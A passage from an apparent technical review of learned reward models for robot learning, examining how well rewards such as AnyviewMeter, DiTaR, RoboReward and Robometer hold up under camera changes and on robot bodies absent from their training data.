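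The direction of movement may explain part of the difference. A rising cube moves up the image from any azimuth, whereas a cube sliding across a table may move sideways in one view and straight away from the camera in another. Another reason may be that the errors for picking up and stacking were already high, which left less accuracy to lose. The experiment doesn't test either explanation, and it has no separate group of cameras for changes in elevation.

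These errors also leave out failed attempts, because Tu and colleagues excluded failures without progress labels from the calculation. The full set for each task contained 360 successes, 120 recoveries and 120 failures. A moved camera could make a cube that ended up behind another cube look as if it were on top, and the table provides little information about such failures.

### Telling the reward where its camera is

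Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the model to work out the camera's position from the image. AnyviewMeter supplies this information directly. It divides each image into an 8-by-8 grid and calculates a ray for each cell, which is the line in space from the camera through the center of that cell. If the camera is at position c, the ray through image point (u, v) has the direction d and moment m:

$$w = (KR)^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d = \frac{w}{\|w\|}, \qquad m = c \times d.$$

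The matrix K describes the lens, and R describes which way the camera points. The vector w points along the ray, and dividing it by its length gives d, which has length 1. Two cameras side by side can have parallel rays with the same d, and the moment m distinguishes them by fixing where each line lies. Together, d and m make six numbers, known as Plücker coordinates. A small network converts them into a form the model can add to the image features for that cell. This addition starts at zero, so training begins with the pretrained model's behavior.

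With one camera on the cube-lifting task, rays reduced the error by 27.0% at the training azimuths, 14.8% at the edge azimuths, 13.9% at the far azimuths and 21.2% with the narrower field of view. The models with and without rays had the same training budget. With rays, scores for the same state also varied less from camera to camera.

The largest improvement was at the training azimuths, so rays made the model more accurate in general without making it especially good at unfamiliar angles. Calculated from the reported percentages, its error was about 0.078 at the training azimuths and 0.085 at the far ones. The paper gives single-camera ray results only for lifting the cube, where ordinary fine-tuning had lost no accuracy at the far azimuths. We therefore don't know whether rays would help a single-camera model with pushing or peg insertion, where the shift substantially reduced accuracy.

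The method requires someone to calibrate the camera by measuring its position, direction and lens. Tu and colleagues have not yet established how much real calibration errors would matter.

### Adding a second camera

A second camera might show an object hidden from the first, which rays can't do. But scoring each video separately and averaging the scores can work less well than using the best camera alone, because a simple average gives poor views as much weight as good ones. Tu and colleagues tested averaging with the original Robometer on 30 attempts at lifting the cube. Scores from the best of five cameras had a correlation of 0.788, presumably with true progress. Averaging that camera's scores with the worst camera's cut the correlation to 0.434, and averaging all five gave 0.501.

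Giving more weight to cameras with better visibility wasn't reliable either. On the peg task, it produced a correlation of 0.646, compared with 0.743 for equal weights. An object can be clearly visible while its movement toward the target is hard to see.

AnyviewMeter instead combines information from both cameras' frames before it produces a score. At each time step, it can also use earlier frames but not later ones. Its errors ranged from 0.028 to 0.047 across all tasks and camera groups, 41% to 69% lower than the errors from averaging two scores after ordinary fine-tuning. For cube pushing in the far-azimuth camera group, the error was 0.163 with one camera, 0.111 with averaging and 0.043 with joint processing.

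Each test camera was paired with the fixed reference camera, which added information, so these results don't show that the reward works with a moved camera alone. AnyviewMeter's errors were similar across the groups, as they would be if the model relied mainly on the reference camera. Testing the reference camera alone would show how much the moved camera contributed, but the main comparison doesn't include that test.

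Rays also account for only a small part of the two-camera improvement, most of which came from the way the model combined the images. On the cube-lifting task, a joint model with the same attention design but no rays had an error of 0.037 at the far azimuths, and adding rays reduced it to 0.034.

Tu and colleagues also tested three tasks on a real Franka arm with a fixed camera and a wrist camera. Joint processing reduced the average error from 0.103 to 0.081 on a mixture of normal, reversed, frozen and recovery clips. Ordinary fine-tuning on both cameras gave similar errors from the fixed camera (0.104) and the wrist camera (0.107). The training data included both camera positions, so this doesn't test whether the reward still works when the camera moves from one to the other. Two of the tasks had only eight test demonstrations each, and none of the demonstrations were failures.

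### How the researchers chose the final models

Training produces many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and researchers have to choose one. Tu and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the lowest validation error on held-out camera groups. The validation and test sets contained different attempts, but the edge and far azimuths had already influenced which checkpoint they kept. Only the narrower field of view played no part in training or selection.

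This matters because the models changed considerably during training. The ordinary fine-tuned models reached their best checkpoints within 8,000 steps, and their validation errors then rose. An engineer who had data only from the familiar cameras might have stopped at a different point and got worse results at the far azimuths. The published errors at those azimuths are therefore probably lower than they would be for a camera introduced after the model is finished. The comparison between methods is less affected, since the researchers selected every adapted model by validation error.

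With the narrower field of view, the error after ordinary fine-tuning ranged from 12% lower to 9% higher than at the training azimuths. This is the cleanest held-out result, and it suggests that a moderate lens change did little harm. It doesn't show the effect of a large change of azimuth, which alters what is in view.

Each trained model also came from a single run. The researchers calculated uncertainty by resampling the test attempts, which doesn't show how much the errors would vary if they retrained the models. They did not use any of the rewards to train a policy.

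### When does a changed score matter?

*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a camera change altered the reward for the same successful video. Its method, DiTaR, learns features intended to leave out irrelevant visual variation, then scores how well recent movement fits the learned course of the task. The paper compared DiTaR with two rewards based on video-prediction models, VIPER and Diffusion Reward, and with ReWiND, which predicts progress. The table shows how much the reward changed.

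| Reward | Simulation, camera turned 8° | Simulation, camera moved | Real video, camera turned 8° | Real video, camera moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiTaR | 28.3% | 24.3% | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| VIPER | 40.9% | 44.6% | 16.1% | 10.2% |
| Diffusion Reward | 44.7% | 42.8% | 34.7% | 32.3% |
| ReWiND | 55.0% | 59.5% | 30.0% | 60.8% |

Turning the camera 8°, which can happen when someone bumps a tripod, changed every reward in simulation by more than a quarter. DiTaR's reward changed least in all four tests. In a separate test on ManiSkill, switching to a second camera changed DiTaR's reward by 3.2%, compared with 18.5% for ReWiND.

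Some of DiTaR's advantage may come from its training data, 95% of which was real robot video from head-mounted and external cameras, while the competing rewards were trained on expert videos of the test tasks.

A reward that always returned the same number would show a 0% change, so a small change doesn't prove that a reward is good. Li and colleagues therefore scrambled the order of the frames, which should lower the reward. DiTaR's reward fell by 19% to 29% in simulation and by 3% to 7% on real video. DiTaR was steadier than its competitors when the camera moved, but in both settings the move still changed its reward about as much as scrambling the frames did.

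Whether such a change would mislead a robot depends on its form. Zhang and colleagues warn that goals given as images can be sensitive to viewpoint, and XIRL's reward, −‖φ(s) − g‖²/κ, shows why. As a simplification, suppose that a new camera shifts every current embedding φ(s) by the same vector b while the goal embedding g stays where it was. The new reward is

$$r'(s) = r(s) - \frac{2}{\kappa}\, b \cdot (\phi(s) - g) - \frac{\|b\|^2}{\kappa}.$$

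The last term lowers every score equally. If all episodes have the same length, this doesn't change which behavior is best. The middle term depends on the state, so it can change the ranking.

For example, let κ be 1 and let the embedding be a single number that rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. The original rewards at the start, halfway point and finish are −1, −0.25 and 0. If the new camera adds 0.5 to every embedding, they become −0.25, 0 and −0.25. The robot now gets the highest reward by stopping halfway, and finishing earns no more than staying at the start. If the camera instead shifted the embeddings by the same amount in a direction unrelated to progress, all three rewards would fall by 0.25 and their order would stay the same.

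A percentage change in average reward doesn't show whether the reward can still guide a robot. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, zooming the camera changed ReWiND's average reward by 42.2%, but the reward still rose during the task and might have remained useful. Researchers should therefore also report whether the reward ranks the same states in the same order in both camera views.

### Training a policy with a moved camera

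A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that froze a learned reward, moved its camera to a held-out position and trained a new policy on the reward's scores. Li and colleagues trained policies with DiTaR, but they kept the simulator's success reward and reported no camera shift in those experiments. Krack and colleagues varied the cameras while training their reward model and then used it to train policies on eight tasks, but they also reported no test with a held-out camera.

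Several papers move the policy's camera instead. In *InfiNoVA* (2026), policies trained from one viewpoint succeeded in 7.5% of attempts from random viewpoints, a relative drop of 88.5%. *ManiVID-3D* (2025) reports a success rate 40.6% higher than that of earlier methods when the viewpoint varied. These experiments test whether a policy can act on images from a new angle, not whether a reward can score them. If one camera supplies images to both the policy and the reward, moving it could make either one fail.

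*MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing experiment. It trained simulated humanoid robots with rewards learned from different camera angles. A pretrained model scored how well videos of the robot matched a written description, and a second model used comparisons of those scores to learn which simulator states were desirable. The robot also received the task's ordinary reward.

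When the videos came from a single camera, its position appeared to matter for some tasks. Across four angles, the average return ranged from 568 to 875 on a running task, from 452 to 724 on a difficult sitting task, and from 912 to 931 on standing. The two side views worked best for sitting, probably because they show the distance between the robot and the chair more clearly. Some angles gave lower averages than training without a visual reward, which scored 648 on running and 512 on sitting. However, each result comes from three runs, and results often varied widely between runs.

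Luo and colleagues learned a separate reward for each camera angle and kept updating it as the policy trained, so none of these cameras was held out. The finished reward also takes simulator states as input, so moving a camera afterward would not affect it. The results suggest that learning a reward from a poor view can make it less useful, but the experiment does not test whether a good reward still works when the camera moves.

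Researchers could test this directly in a simulator. The policy would receive exact positions, as in X-MAGICAL, so moving the camera would affect only the reward. The researchers would train one set of policies on the frozen reward's scores from the original camera and another on its scores from the moved camera, then compare both with policies trained on the ground-truth reward.

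## Have rewards trained on many real robots been tested on truly new ones?

Most of the rewards discussed so far were trained on a few robot bodies doing a few tasks. A reward trained on a dozen or more real robots might work better on a new one. Two projects from 2026 trained such rewards by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL, an openly available vision-language model, to judge a video of a robot against a written instruction.

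Lee and colleagues trained 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of RoboReward, their 1-to-5 grading model. They also released a benchmark, RoboRewardBench, and used it to compare RoboReward with 20 other models. Robometer has 4 billion parameters and gives a progress score and a probability of success for every frame.

Both projects present their models as general-purpose. The strength of the evidence that they work on a new robot depends on what the researchers kept out of the training data.

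### What RoboRewardBench holds out

Lee and colleagues count 14 types of robot body in RoboRewardBench's 2,831 episodes. Most come from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of datasets from many laboratories. Another 1,000 come from RoboArena, in which people graded policies running on DROID, a standard setup with a Franka arm.

Lee and colleagues divided each source's original task descriptions among the training, validation and test sets. If "open the drawer" is a test description, it isn't the original description of any training episode from the same source. This split doesn't separate robots, cameras or laboratories. They list training episodes for all 23 of the benchmark's subsets, from 97 for the smallest to 7,337 for RoboArena, so RoboRewardBench tests new tasks on robots that appear in the training data.

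RoboReward 8B had the lowest overall mean absolute error (MAE), at 0.665 of a grade, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691. The overall MAE is the average of the errors on the 23 subsets, so 19 episodes from a wheelchair-mounted arm count as much as the 1,000 from RoboArena.

The average hides a wide spread. RoboReward 8B's error ranged from 0.100 to 1.394, with the worst result on a pair of xArms handling towels. GPT-5 ranged from 0.211 to 1.366. (The paper's text cites 0.283 as one of GPT-5's good results and attributes the 1.366 to a PR2 robot, but the full results table puts 1.366 under the two xArms.)

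It would be easy to read this spread as a difference between robots. The subsets below suggest otherwise.

| Robot | Subset | Training episodes | MAE, Qwen3-VL 8B before fine-tuning | MAE, RoboReward 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xArm | UCSD Pick Place | 2,384 | 0.540 | 0.100 |
| xArm | UCSD Kitchen | 393 | 0.895 | 0.947 |
| Franka | KAIST Nonprehensile Objects | 406 | 0.755 | 0.396 |
| Franka | Austin VIOLA | 167 | 0.700 | 1.200 |
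| Cobotta | LSMO | 97 | 1.423 | 0.493 |
| Two xArms | UTokyo xArm Bimanual | 161 | 1.085 | 1.394 |

The task, the scene and the kind of failure seem to affect the error at least as much as the robot's body. On the xArm, the error was 0.100 in one dataset and 0.947 in another. On the Franka, the most common robot in the benchmark with 1,743 test episodes, it ranged from 0.396 to 1.200 across subsets. The Cobotta subset had the fewest training episodes of any test subset but a below-average error.

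Fine-tuning lowered the error on 19 of the 23 subsets but raised it on three, including the two-armed robot. Training on a robot therefore doesn't guarantee that the reward will score it accurately, although each of those three subsets has fewer than 100 test episodes.

The way the researchers produced the labels also affects the results. They used GPT-5 mini to help plan the altered instructions that turn successes into failures, and discarded examples whose grades it rejected. A person then checked every test example while GPT-5 mini's reasoning was on the screen. This could favor both GPT-5 mini and RoboReward, which was trained on labels produced in much the same way. On RoboArena, where people graded real attempts, fine-tuning reduced the 8B model's error by only 0.079, from 0.847 to 0.768, compared with an average reduction of 0.234 on the other subsets.

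One experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closer to testing transfer between robot bodies. They trained a 4B model with failures only from RoboArena's Franka setup, plus successes from all the other datasets. Its error on RoboArena was 0.797, about the same as with the full training data (0.806), but its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. They conclude that failures from one platform are not enough to train a general reward.

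Another explanation is that the model may have learned to give a high grade to anything that looked like the Open X-Embodiment footage. All of that footage had perfect grades in training, so this would have reduced the model's training error. To test whether training on one robot body's failures helps a reward detect failures on another, researchers would have to leave the second body out of training entirely.

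### Three robots absent from Robometer's training data

*Robometer* notes that earlier large reward models were tested mainly on held-out parts of their own training datasets, which contain familiar arms, camera angles or scenes. Its researchers therefore recorded a new test set at three institutions. The paper describes 976 trajectories and six embodiments, including human hands, and says three of the six were absent from the training data. Its appendix table lists only 571 trajectories, from five robots.

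The training set, RBM-1M, has 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 robot bodies, along with human videos. Each annotated video counts as one trajectory, so two camera views of the same run can count twice. One source contributed 216,911 trajectories from 34,098 long recordings because the researchers also counted the shorter skills within each recording.

The paper says explicitly that two of the test robots, the single-armed SO-101 and a two-armed Trossen, are not in RBM-1M. The third absent robot must be a pair of Koch arms, since none of the listed data sources uses them. The training data does include Franka arms, xArms and human hands. RoboReward's data table doesn't list any of the three test robots either.

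Robometer has an overall Kendall's tau of 0.64, compared with 0.47 for RoboReward 8B and 0.50 for RoboReward 4B. But each figure averages six datasets, three of which show familiar robots. The next table separates those three from the rest and gives group means calculated from the paper's figures. The middle column of scores is for a version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data.

| Test set | Listed trajectories | Robometer | Robometer, RoboReward data only | RoboReward 8B |
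|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koch (new) | 150 | 0.477 | 0.533 | 0.264 |
| Trossen (new) | 27 | 0.569 | 0.646 | 0.389 |
| SO-101 (new) | 30 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| **Mean, new robots** | | **0.638** | **0.615** | **0.473** |
| Franka, USC (familiar) | 24 | 0.625 | 0.583 | 0.625 |
| Franka, MIT (familiar) | 304 | 0.572 | 0.479 | 0.396 |
| xArm (familiar) | 36 | 0.750 | 0.403 | 0.347 |
| **Mean, familiar robots** | | **0.649** | **0.488** | **0.456** |

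Robometer ranked attempts almost as well on the new robots as on the familiar ones. The gap stays small when each dataset is weighted by its number of listed trajectories, with means of 0.55 for new robots and 0.59 for familiar ones. When Robometer chose the better of two attempts, it was right 76% to 90% of the time on the new robots and 75% to 89% on the familiar ones.

This is encouraging, but the groups differ in more than the robot. The SO-101 result raises the new robots' average considerably, and the other two average 0.52. RoboReward 4B, RoboReward 8B and TOPReward also got their highest scores, or tied them, on the SO-101 recordings, so those attempts were probably easy to rank. The Koch set is more varied, with 20 tasks.

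In Robometer's test, the laboratory, scene, tasks and camera changed along with the robot. A low score on the Koch arms could be due to any of these changes, and a high score on the SO-101 could be due to easy tasks. A better-controlled test would have a Franka and a pair of Koch arms attempt the same tasks with the same camera and similar failures.

The test also lacks a good reference point on familiar data. Robometer's other test set comes from the same sources as its training data, but its only failures are from simulation, so the paper reports value-order correlation (VOC) there but not tau. VOC was 0.92 on this familiar set and 0.94 on the new recordings. A reward is unlikely to work better in unfamiliar scenes, so either the new recordings are easier or VOC can't detect the difference.

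The table also compares Robometer trained on RoboReward's 45,072 examples with Robometer trained on the larger RBM-1M. With RBM-1M, mean tau was 0.16 higher on the familiar robots but only 0.02 higher on the new ones, and it was lower on the Koch and Trossen arms. The test datasets are too small to be conclusive, but RBM-1M's million trajectories may help mainly with the robots they contain.

Some of Robometer's lead over RoboReward may also come from their output formats. RoboReward has only five grades, so it will often produce ties, which earn no credit in this version of tau. *Robometer* also compares the two models on RoboRewardBench, where both gave grades from 1 to 5. The version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data had an MAE of 0.75, against 0.85 for RoboReward 4B, so Robometer's advantage doesn't depend entirely on its finer scale.

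### Which policy tests used a new robot?

Both projects also used their rewards to improve policies on real robots. How to describe each test fairly depends on whether the robot was in the reward's training data.

| Reward | Test robot | In the reward's training data? | How the policy used the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | WidowX | Yes | Trial and error from a pretrained policy | 5% to 50%; 10% to 80% |
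| Robometer | Franka (DROID) | Yes | Trial and error from a pretrained policy | 20% to 85%; 20% to 70% |
| Robometer | SO-101 | No | Learning from recorded attempts | 2.4 times the success rate of the best competing reward |
| Robometer | Trossen | No | Choosing demonstrations to imitate | 4.5 times the success rate of the best competing method |

Lee and colleagues tested RoboReward on a WidowX arm with two tasks: moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. The starting policy had learned from BridgeData V2, a large set of WidowX demonstrations. They improved it with DSRL, an algorithm that leaves the policy itself unchanged and learns to choose the random noise that the policy turns into movements. Training ran for 6,000 steps per task. For comparison, they trained other policies with success labels from a person and with grades from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics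 model.

Human labels raised success to 75% on the monkey task and 90% on the drawer. With the starting policy as the baseline and the human-trained policy as the ground truth, RoboReward's normalized scores are

$$\frac{50-5}{75-5} = 0.64 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{80-10}{90-10} = 0.88.$$

The policies trained with Gemini's grades succeeded in 10% and 45% of attempts, with scores of 0.07 and 0.44. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the results for RoboReward and the human labels on the drawer task differ by only two attempts.

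Gemini's mistakes show how a reward can mislead a policy. It gave full marks to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. When the researchers asked it to describe the failed attempt, its description included the gripper closing around the handle and pulling, but the video didn't clearly show either.

RoboReward's results are good, but they don't show that it transfers to a new body, because its training data includes 3,826 episodes with a WidowX, from the same family of recordings that trained the policy. Only the two tasks and their settings were new.

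The same is true of Robometer's results with the DROID setup. The policy, π₀, had already trained on DROID data, and so had both rewards, Robometer and RoboReward. On a task that involved taking a bowl out of a dish rack, 10,000 steps of practice with Robometer raised success from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task (putting corn in a pot, then covering it), Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%.

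The comparison used RoboReward 4B, which had scored slightly better than the 8B version in Robometer's own ranking test but much worse on RoboRewardBench. The reward models' outputs also determined when an episode counted as a success and ended. Robometer has a separate output for this, whereas for RoboReward a grade of 5 counted as success. In the bowl experiment, RoboReward produced 45 false successes and 6 correct ones, while Robometer produced no false successes and 18 correct ones. The difference between the policies therefore reflects success detection as well as the quality of the progress scores. Nobody trained a policy with human rewards on these tasks, so a normalized score can't be calculated.

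Robometer also did better than RoboReward 4B at detecting failures on a DROID arm in new scenes. Averaged over seven tasks, it correctly identified 77% of failures and 70% of successes, compared with 69% and 63% for RoboReward 4B.

The SO-101 experiment is more relevant to transfer because that robot was absent from RBM-1M. The policy learned offline, from a fixed set of recordings and without practicing. For putting bread in an oven, there were 30 successful recordings and 45 failures. For putting a bowl on a plate, there were 20 successes and 15 failures, plus the same numbers for each of two other tasks.

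The algorithm, implicit Q-learning, estimates how much better each recorded action was than expected. This quantity is the advantage, A(s, a). The policy then imitates the recorded actions, with weights proportional to

$$e^{A(s,a)/\beta},$$

where β controls how strongly it favors the better ones. The reward model affects the policy only through its influence on A. If it scores a fumble highly, the policy will copy the fumble.

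On average, policies trained with Robometer succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best competing reward for each task. They also outperformed policies trained on a reward given only at the end of a successful attempt. XIRL also outperformed a sparse ground-truth reward in X-MAGICAL, perhaps for a similar reason. Robometer worked best with a discount factor of 0.9, at which a reward 50 steps away keeps only about 0.5% of its value, so a reward that arrives only at the end gives almost no guidance about the first actions.

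This is evidence that the reward can help train a robot that was not in its training data. It is weaker evidence than a full retraining test would give, because the recordings already contained competent demonstrations on the SO-101. The policy also could not try new behavior during training, so it had no chance to find useless movements that earned a high score. The SO-101 recordings in the ranking test came from the same two setups as the policy experiment, so the two good results are not independent.

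On the two-armed Trossen, the researchers used Robometer only to choose good demonstrations, not to reward a robot as it learned. They cut 50 long recordings into 615 clips, used Robometer to retrieve the 100 most suitable clips for each task, and fine-tuned a pretrained policy to imitate them. Averaged over two tasks, this policy succeeded 4.5 times as often as policies trained on clips from the best competing method. Zhang and colleagues caution that retrieval tests mainly measure how well a reward compares clips, and can succeed even if the scores mean little in absolute terms.

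So in the four tests, the only robots that learned by trial and error were ones the reward had already trained on. The unfamiliar robots learned from recordings.

### Can anyone confirm that a robot is unseen?

RBM-1M is only the data used to fine-tune the reward, so a robot missing from it may still have appeared in the vast collection of images and text that Qwen3-VL was trained on earlier. That collection could have included, for example, photographs of an SO-101 or videos of people assembling one.

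*Robometer* guarantees that its test recordings are absent from the training data of every model it compares. This is plausible for newly made recordings, but the paper also lists the training data of two competing methods as unknown: GVL, which uses GPT-5 mini to estimate progress, and TOPReward, which uses an unmodified Qwen3-VL. Robometer and RoboReward both start from Qwen3-VL models, so the same uncertainty applies to them. The guarantee can cover particular videos, but it can't rule out pictures of the robots in the pretraining data.

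Another problem is that RoboRewardBench uses robot videos that were already public. Its split keeps test tasks out of RoboReward's fine-tuning data, but GPT-5 and Gemini may have been trained on the test videos. Lee and colleagues note that little technical information is available about such models. A high score from one of them could reflect general ability, earlier exposure to the test videos, or both.

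Product photographs of a robot in the pretraining data don't teach a model to reward that robot, because they have no progress scores. They could still help the model tell the gripper from the object it is holding, which is part of what makes a new body difficult. Success on the SO-101 might then show that a reward can transfer to a robot the base model already recognized. That result would be useful to an engineer with an SO-101, but much less informative for one with a custom-built gripper.

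The test results give a rough idea of how much pretraining contributes. TOPReward, which has no reward training, had a tau of 0.533 on the SO-101, 0.183 on the Koch arms and −0.292 on the Trossen. Pretraining alone seems to help a lot on the SO-101 recordings but not on the others. The researchers also trained ReWiND, a smaller network that doesn't start from a vision-language model, on RBM-1M. Its average tau over all six test sets was 0.014. ReWiND and Robometer also differ in size and design, but the result suggests that Robometer's performance on new robots depends heavily on pretraining data that nobody outside the company can search.

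Researchers can't prove that a common commercial arm is missing from such data. They could give a robot a gripper with an unusual shape, built after the base model's release, and keep pictures of it off the internet until the test is over. They could also score the same recordings with the base model before its reward training. If the base model already ranked the attempts well, the reward training would explain little of the result.

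## How can overlap between demonstrations pass for transfer?

A robot absent from a reward's training data can still be an easy test if its body or behavior closely resembles that of the demonstrators. Researchers may also use data from the new robot at another stage, such as when they compute the goal, train the policy or choose between models.

### A stick between two sticks

When Zakka and colleagues held out X-MAGICAL's medium stick, the training videos still showed a shorter stick and a longer one. The reward could therefore succeed by interpolating between those two lengths.

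A simple calculation shows why this is easier. Suppose a reward's error e depends on stick length ℓ and is zero at two training lengths, 1 and 3. If the error's second derivative never exceeds M in size, which means that the error can't bend sharply as the length changes, then

$$|e(\ell)| \le \frac{M}{2}\,\big|(\ell-1)(\ell-3)\big|.$$

The error is at most M/2 for a stick of length 2 and at most 4M for a stick of length 5, a limit eight times as large. The formula gives no limit for a gripper because it depends on stick length, and a gripper isn't a stick.

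Results from Mattson and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained six rewards on the short stick, the long stick and the gripper, then used them to score 400 recordings of each body, including the held-out medium stick. XIRL trained on successful demonstrations had a Kendall's tau of 0.76 on the short stick, 0.78 on the medium stick and 0.81 on the long stick. For five of the six rewards, the medium stick's tau was between the other two sticks' or tied with one of them. The weakest reward had taus of 0.22, 0.44 and 0.65 on the short, medium and long sticks, with the medium stick almost exactly halfway.

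Mattson and colleagues note that holding out the medium stick barely lowered performance, which they expected of rewards that don't overfit to any one body. But the drop should also be smallest for a stick whose length falls between those of two training sticks. Longer sticks may also be easier to score, whichever bodies are in the training set. Retraining the same rewards with the medium stick included would show how much holding it out had lowered performance.

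A useful control is to report the distance between the held-out body and the nearest training body. Length works for the sticks but not for the gripper. Average demonstration length, in steps, gives a rough measure that covers all four:

| Held-out body | Nearest training body | Gap (steps) | Between two training bodies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stick | Medium stick | 11.9 | No |
| Medium stick | Long stick | 11.9 | Yes |
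| Short stick | Medium stick | 21.8 | Yes |
| Gripper | Short stick | 29.1 | No |

How far a body is from the others depends on the measure. The short stick is at one end of the range by physical length, but by demonstration length it falls between the medium stick and the gripper. A better measure would compare the block arrangements that two bodies produce on the way to the goal, since the reward has to score those arrangements. A body far from the others is also not necessarily harder to train. The long stick is outside the range of the other bodies in both physical length and demonstration length, yet it is the easiest to train.

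Four bodies are too few to show how performance changes with distance, but software can generate more. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on about 1,000 computer-generated humanoids, quadrupeds and hexapods, then ran it on real robots. The same approach could also test a reward, using generated sticks of many lengths and grippers with many arm shapes. A plot of normalized score against distance would show whether the reward worked only on bodies close to those in its training set.

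### Training on one body

Researchers can rule out interpolation between bodies by training on demonstrations from only one. In *Learn what matters*, Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques (2022) did this with X-MAGICAL's gripper and long stick, which they considered the two most different bodies. They trained each on demonstrations from the other, using a method called UDIL and a version of XIRL restricted to one demonstrator.

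UDIL starts from the simulator's 16-number description of the scene and tries to keep only the numbers that matter for the task. It forms real pairs of states, taken 15 steps apart in a demonstration, and fake pairs, made by picking two states at random. It then looks for a reduced description f that makes the two kinds of pair easy to tell apart:

$$\max_f\; I\big((f(S), f(S'));\,Y\big).$$

Here S and S′ are the two states, and Y indicates whether the pair is real. The mutual information I measures how much knowing the pair reduces uncertainty about Y. Franzmeyer and colleagues estimated it separately for each of the 16 numbers and kept the numbers with the highest estimates, stopping where more numbers added little.

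The method dropped the robot's position and orientation, and the distances between the robot and the blocks. This left nine numbers: each block's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the zone. The method based the reward on the distance between the current values of these numbers and their average values at the end of the demonstrations.

Over six random seeds, UDIL came close to the maximum score and beat XIRL in both directions. It also beat XIRL when the gripper or the long stick learned from one of the other two sticks. Franzmeyer and colleagues give these scores only as plots. They doubled the training time because the policies had not finished learning in the original time.

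This is good evidence that demonstrations from one body can be enough to identify the task's goal. But UDIL's reward no longer includes the robot, so a gripper and a stick that have put the blocks in the same places get identical scores. The reward therefore never has to handle an image of an unfamiliar robot. Franzmeyer and colleagues say that applying their method to high-dimensional observations would need further work.

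The comparison with XIRL is also limited, because XIRL was given numbers from the simulator instead of images, and only one demonstrator, although it was designed to learn by comparing several. Its lower scores therefore don't show how well the image-based version would transfer from a single body.

Testing the image-based version would take fairly little computing time. X-MAGICAL has 12 ordered pairs of bodies, such as the gripper for learning and the short stick for testing. Based on the running times Zakka and colleagues report, training policies for all 12 pairs with five seeds each would take about 30 hours on their desktop computer, and training the four encoders would add about two hours.

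Researchers would need to keep the total number of videos constant, for example by comparing 900 videos of one body with 300 of each of three. Even then, three bodies could give better results either because one of the added bodies closely resembles the test robot or because their variety helped the reward identify the task, as theory suggests it should. To separate these explanations, researchers could train one reward on the short and long sticks and another on the long stick and the gripper, then test both on the medium stick. If the first reward does much better, training on both a shorter and a longer stick probably matters more than variety.

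### Demonstrations that all succeed

Very different robot bodies can produce similar demonstrations. X-MAGICAL's demonstrations all succeed and start from similar block arrangements. A reward tested only on such recordings could score a new body correctly by recognizing a familiar sequence of arrangements.

The retraining test gives some protection, because a new policy fails many times before it succeeds. Zakka and colleagues also trained XIRL's reward on three bodies and plotted it on an unsuccessful run by the fourth, the short stick. The reward followed the ground truth closely, which is encouraging, but this is only one run.

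Mattson and colleagues tested how much XIRL's transfer depends on the demonstrators' success. They added random actions to policies trained on the ground-truth reward to make them perform worse. They then collected 600 recordings per body, with equal numbers for each count of blocks delivered, and used 200 for training and 400 for testing.

XIRL could train the held-out medium stick after learning from successful demonstrations, but not after learning from the same number of demonstrations with a mix of successful and failed ones. The bodies and reinforcement learning settings were the same in both cases, so XIRL's success with new bodies depends on all the demonstrators having finished the task.

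The mixed set also contained fewer successes. If the training recordings were split as evenly as the full set, only about 50 per body delivered all three blocks. Some of the damage could have come from losing successes, not from adding failures. The study doesn't train XIRL on those successes alone, which would separate the two effects and show whether a laboratory could simply discard its failed demonstrations.

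It does compare several ways of using feedback about quality:

- **Pairwise comparisons:** The reward learned from 5,000 judgments about which of two videos was better, including pairs that showed different bodies.
- **Buckets:** The researchers sorted videos into 18 groups by quality, and XIRL aligned videos only within a group. This kept it from matching the end of a failure with the end of a success.
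- **Triplets:** The encoder learned from rankings of three videos, placing the best closer to the second best than the second best was to the worst.

A fourth reward, the goal classifier, learned to distinguish images of the finished task from frames of the mixed videos. The table shows how well each reward ranked recordings of the medium stick and what a new policy learned from that reward.

| Reward | Kendall's tau, medium stick | Policy trained on the reward |
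|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successes only | 0.78 | Consistently delivered all three blocks |
| Pairwise comparisons | 0.80 | Best of the rewards trained on mixed data |
| XIRL with buckets | 0.52 | Slightly worse than pairwise comparisons |
| XIRL, mixed data | 0.61 | No block close to the zone |
| Goal classifier | 0.61 | Poor |
| Triplets | 0.44 | About as poor as the goal classifier |

Feedback recovered much of what XIRL had lost, but none of the rewards trained on mixed data matched XIRL trained on successes. Sorting 600 videos into buckets may be more practical than comparing 5,000 pairs, because it takes far fewer judgments. However, a program produced all the labels from the ground-truth reward, and the results might be worse with people, who make mistakes and disagree.

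The table also gives rare evidence that a better score on recordings of a held-out body doesn't guarantee a better policy. XIRL trained on mixed data ranked the medium stick's recordings better, as measured by Kendall's tau, than the version with buckets did, but it trained a far worse policy.

To check for overlap in behavior, researchers should include failed and partly successful runs by the new body in their recorded tests. They should also start some retraining episodes differently, for example with the robot above the blocks or with one block already delivered. Training a policy on the ground-truth reward from the same starting positions would show whether those positions are simply harder.

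### When the goal includes the new robot

XIRL's goal embedding is the average embedding of the demonstrations' final frames. If any of those frames come from demonstrations by the gripper, the gripper isn't fully held out, even if the encoder never trained on it.

The XIRL paper doesn't settle whether this happened. Zakka and colleagues define the goal embedding as an average over a dataset called D_all, which is also their name for the demonstrations of all four bodies. They later say that they left the learner's body out of the data for the cross-embodiment experiments and trained each encoder on the other three. The most natural reading is that they left that body out of the goal embedding too, but they don't say so explicitly. They have released their code, so anyone who repeats the experiment can check which videos go into the goal embedding.

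The possible effect is easy to calculate. Let g₃ be the average final embedding for the three sticks and g_G the average for the gripper. With equal numbers of demonstrations from all four bodies, the goal becomes

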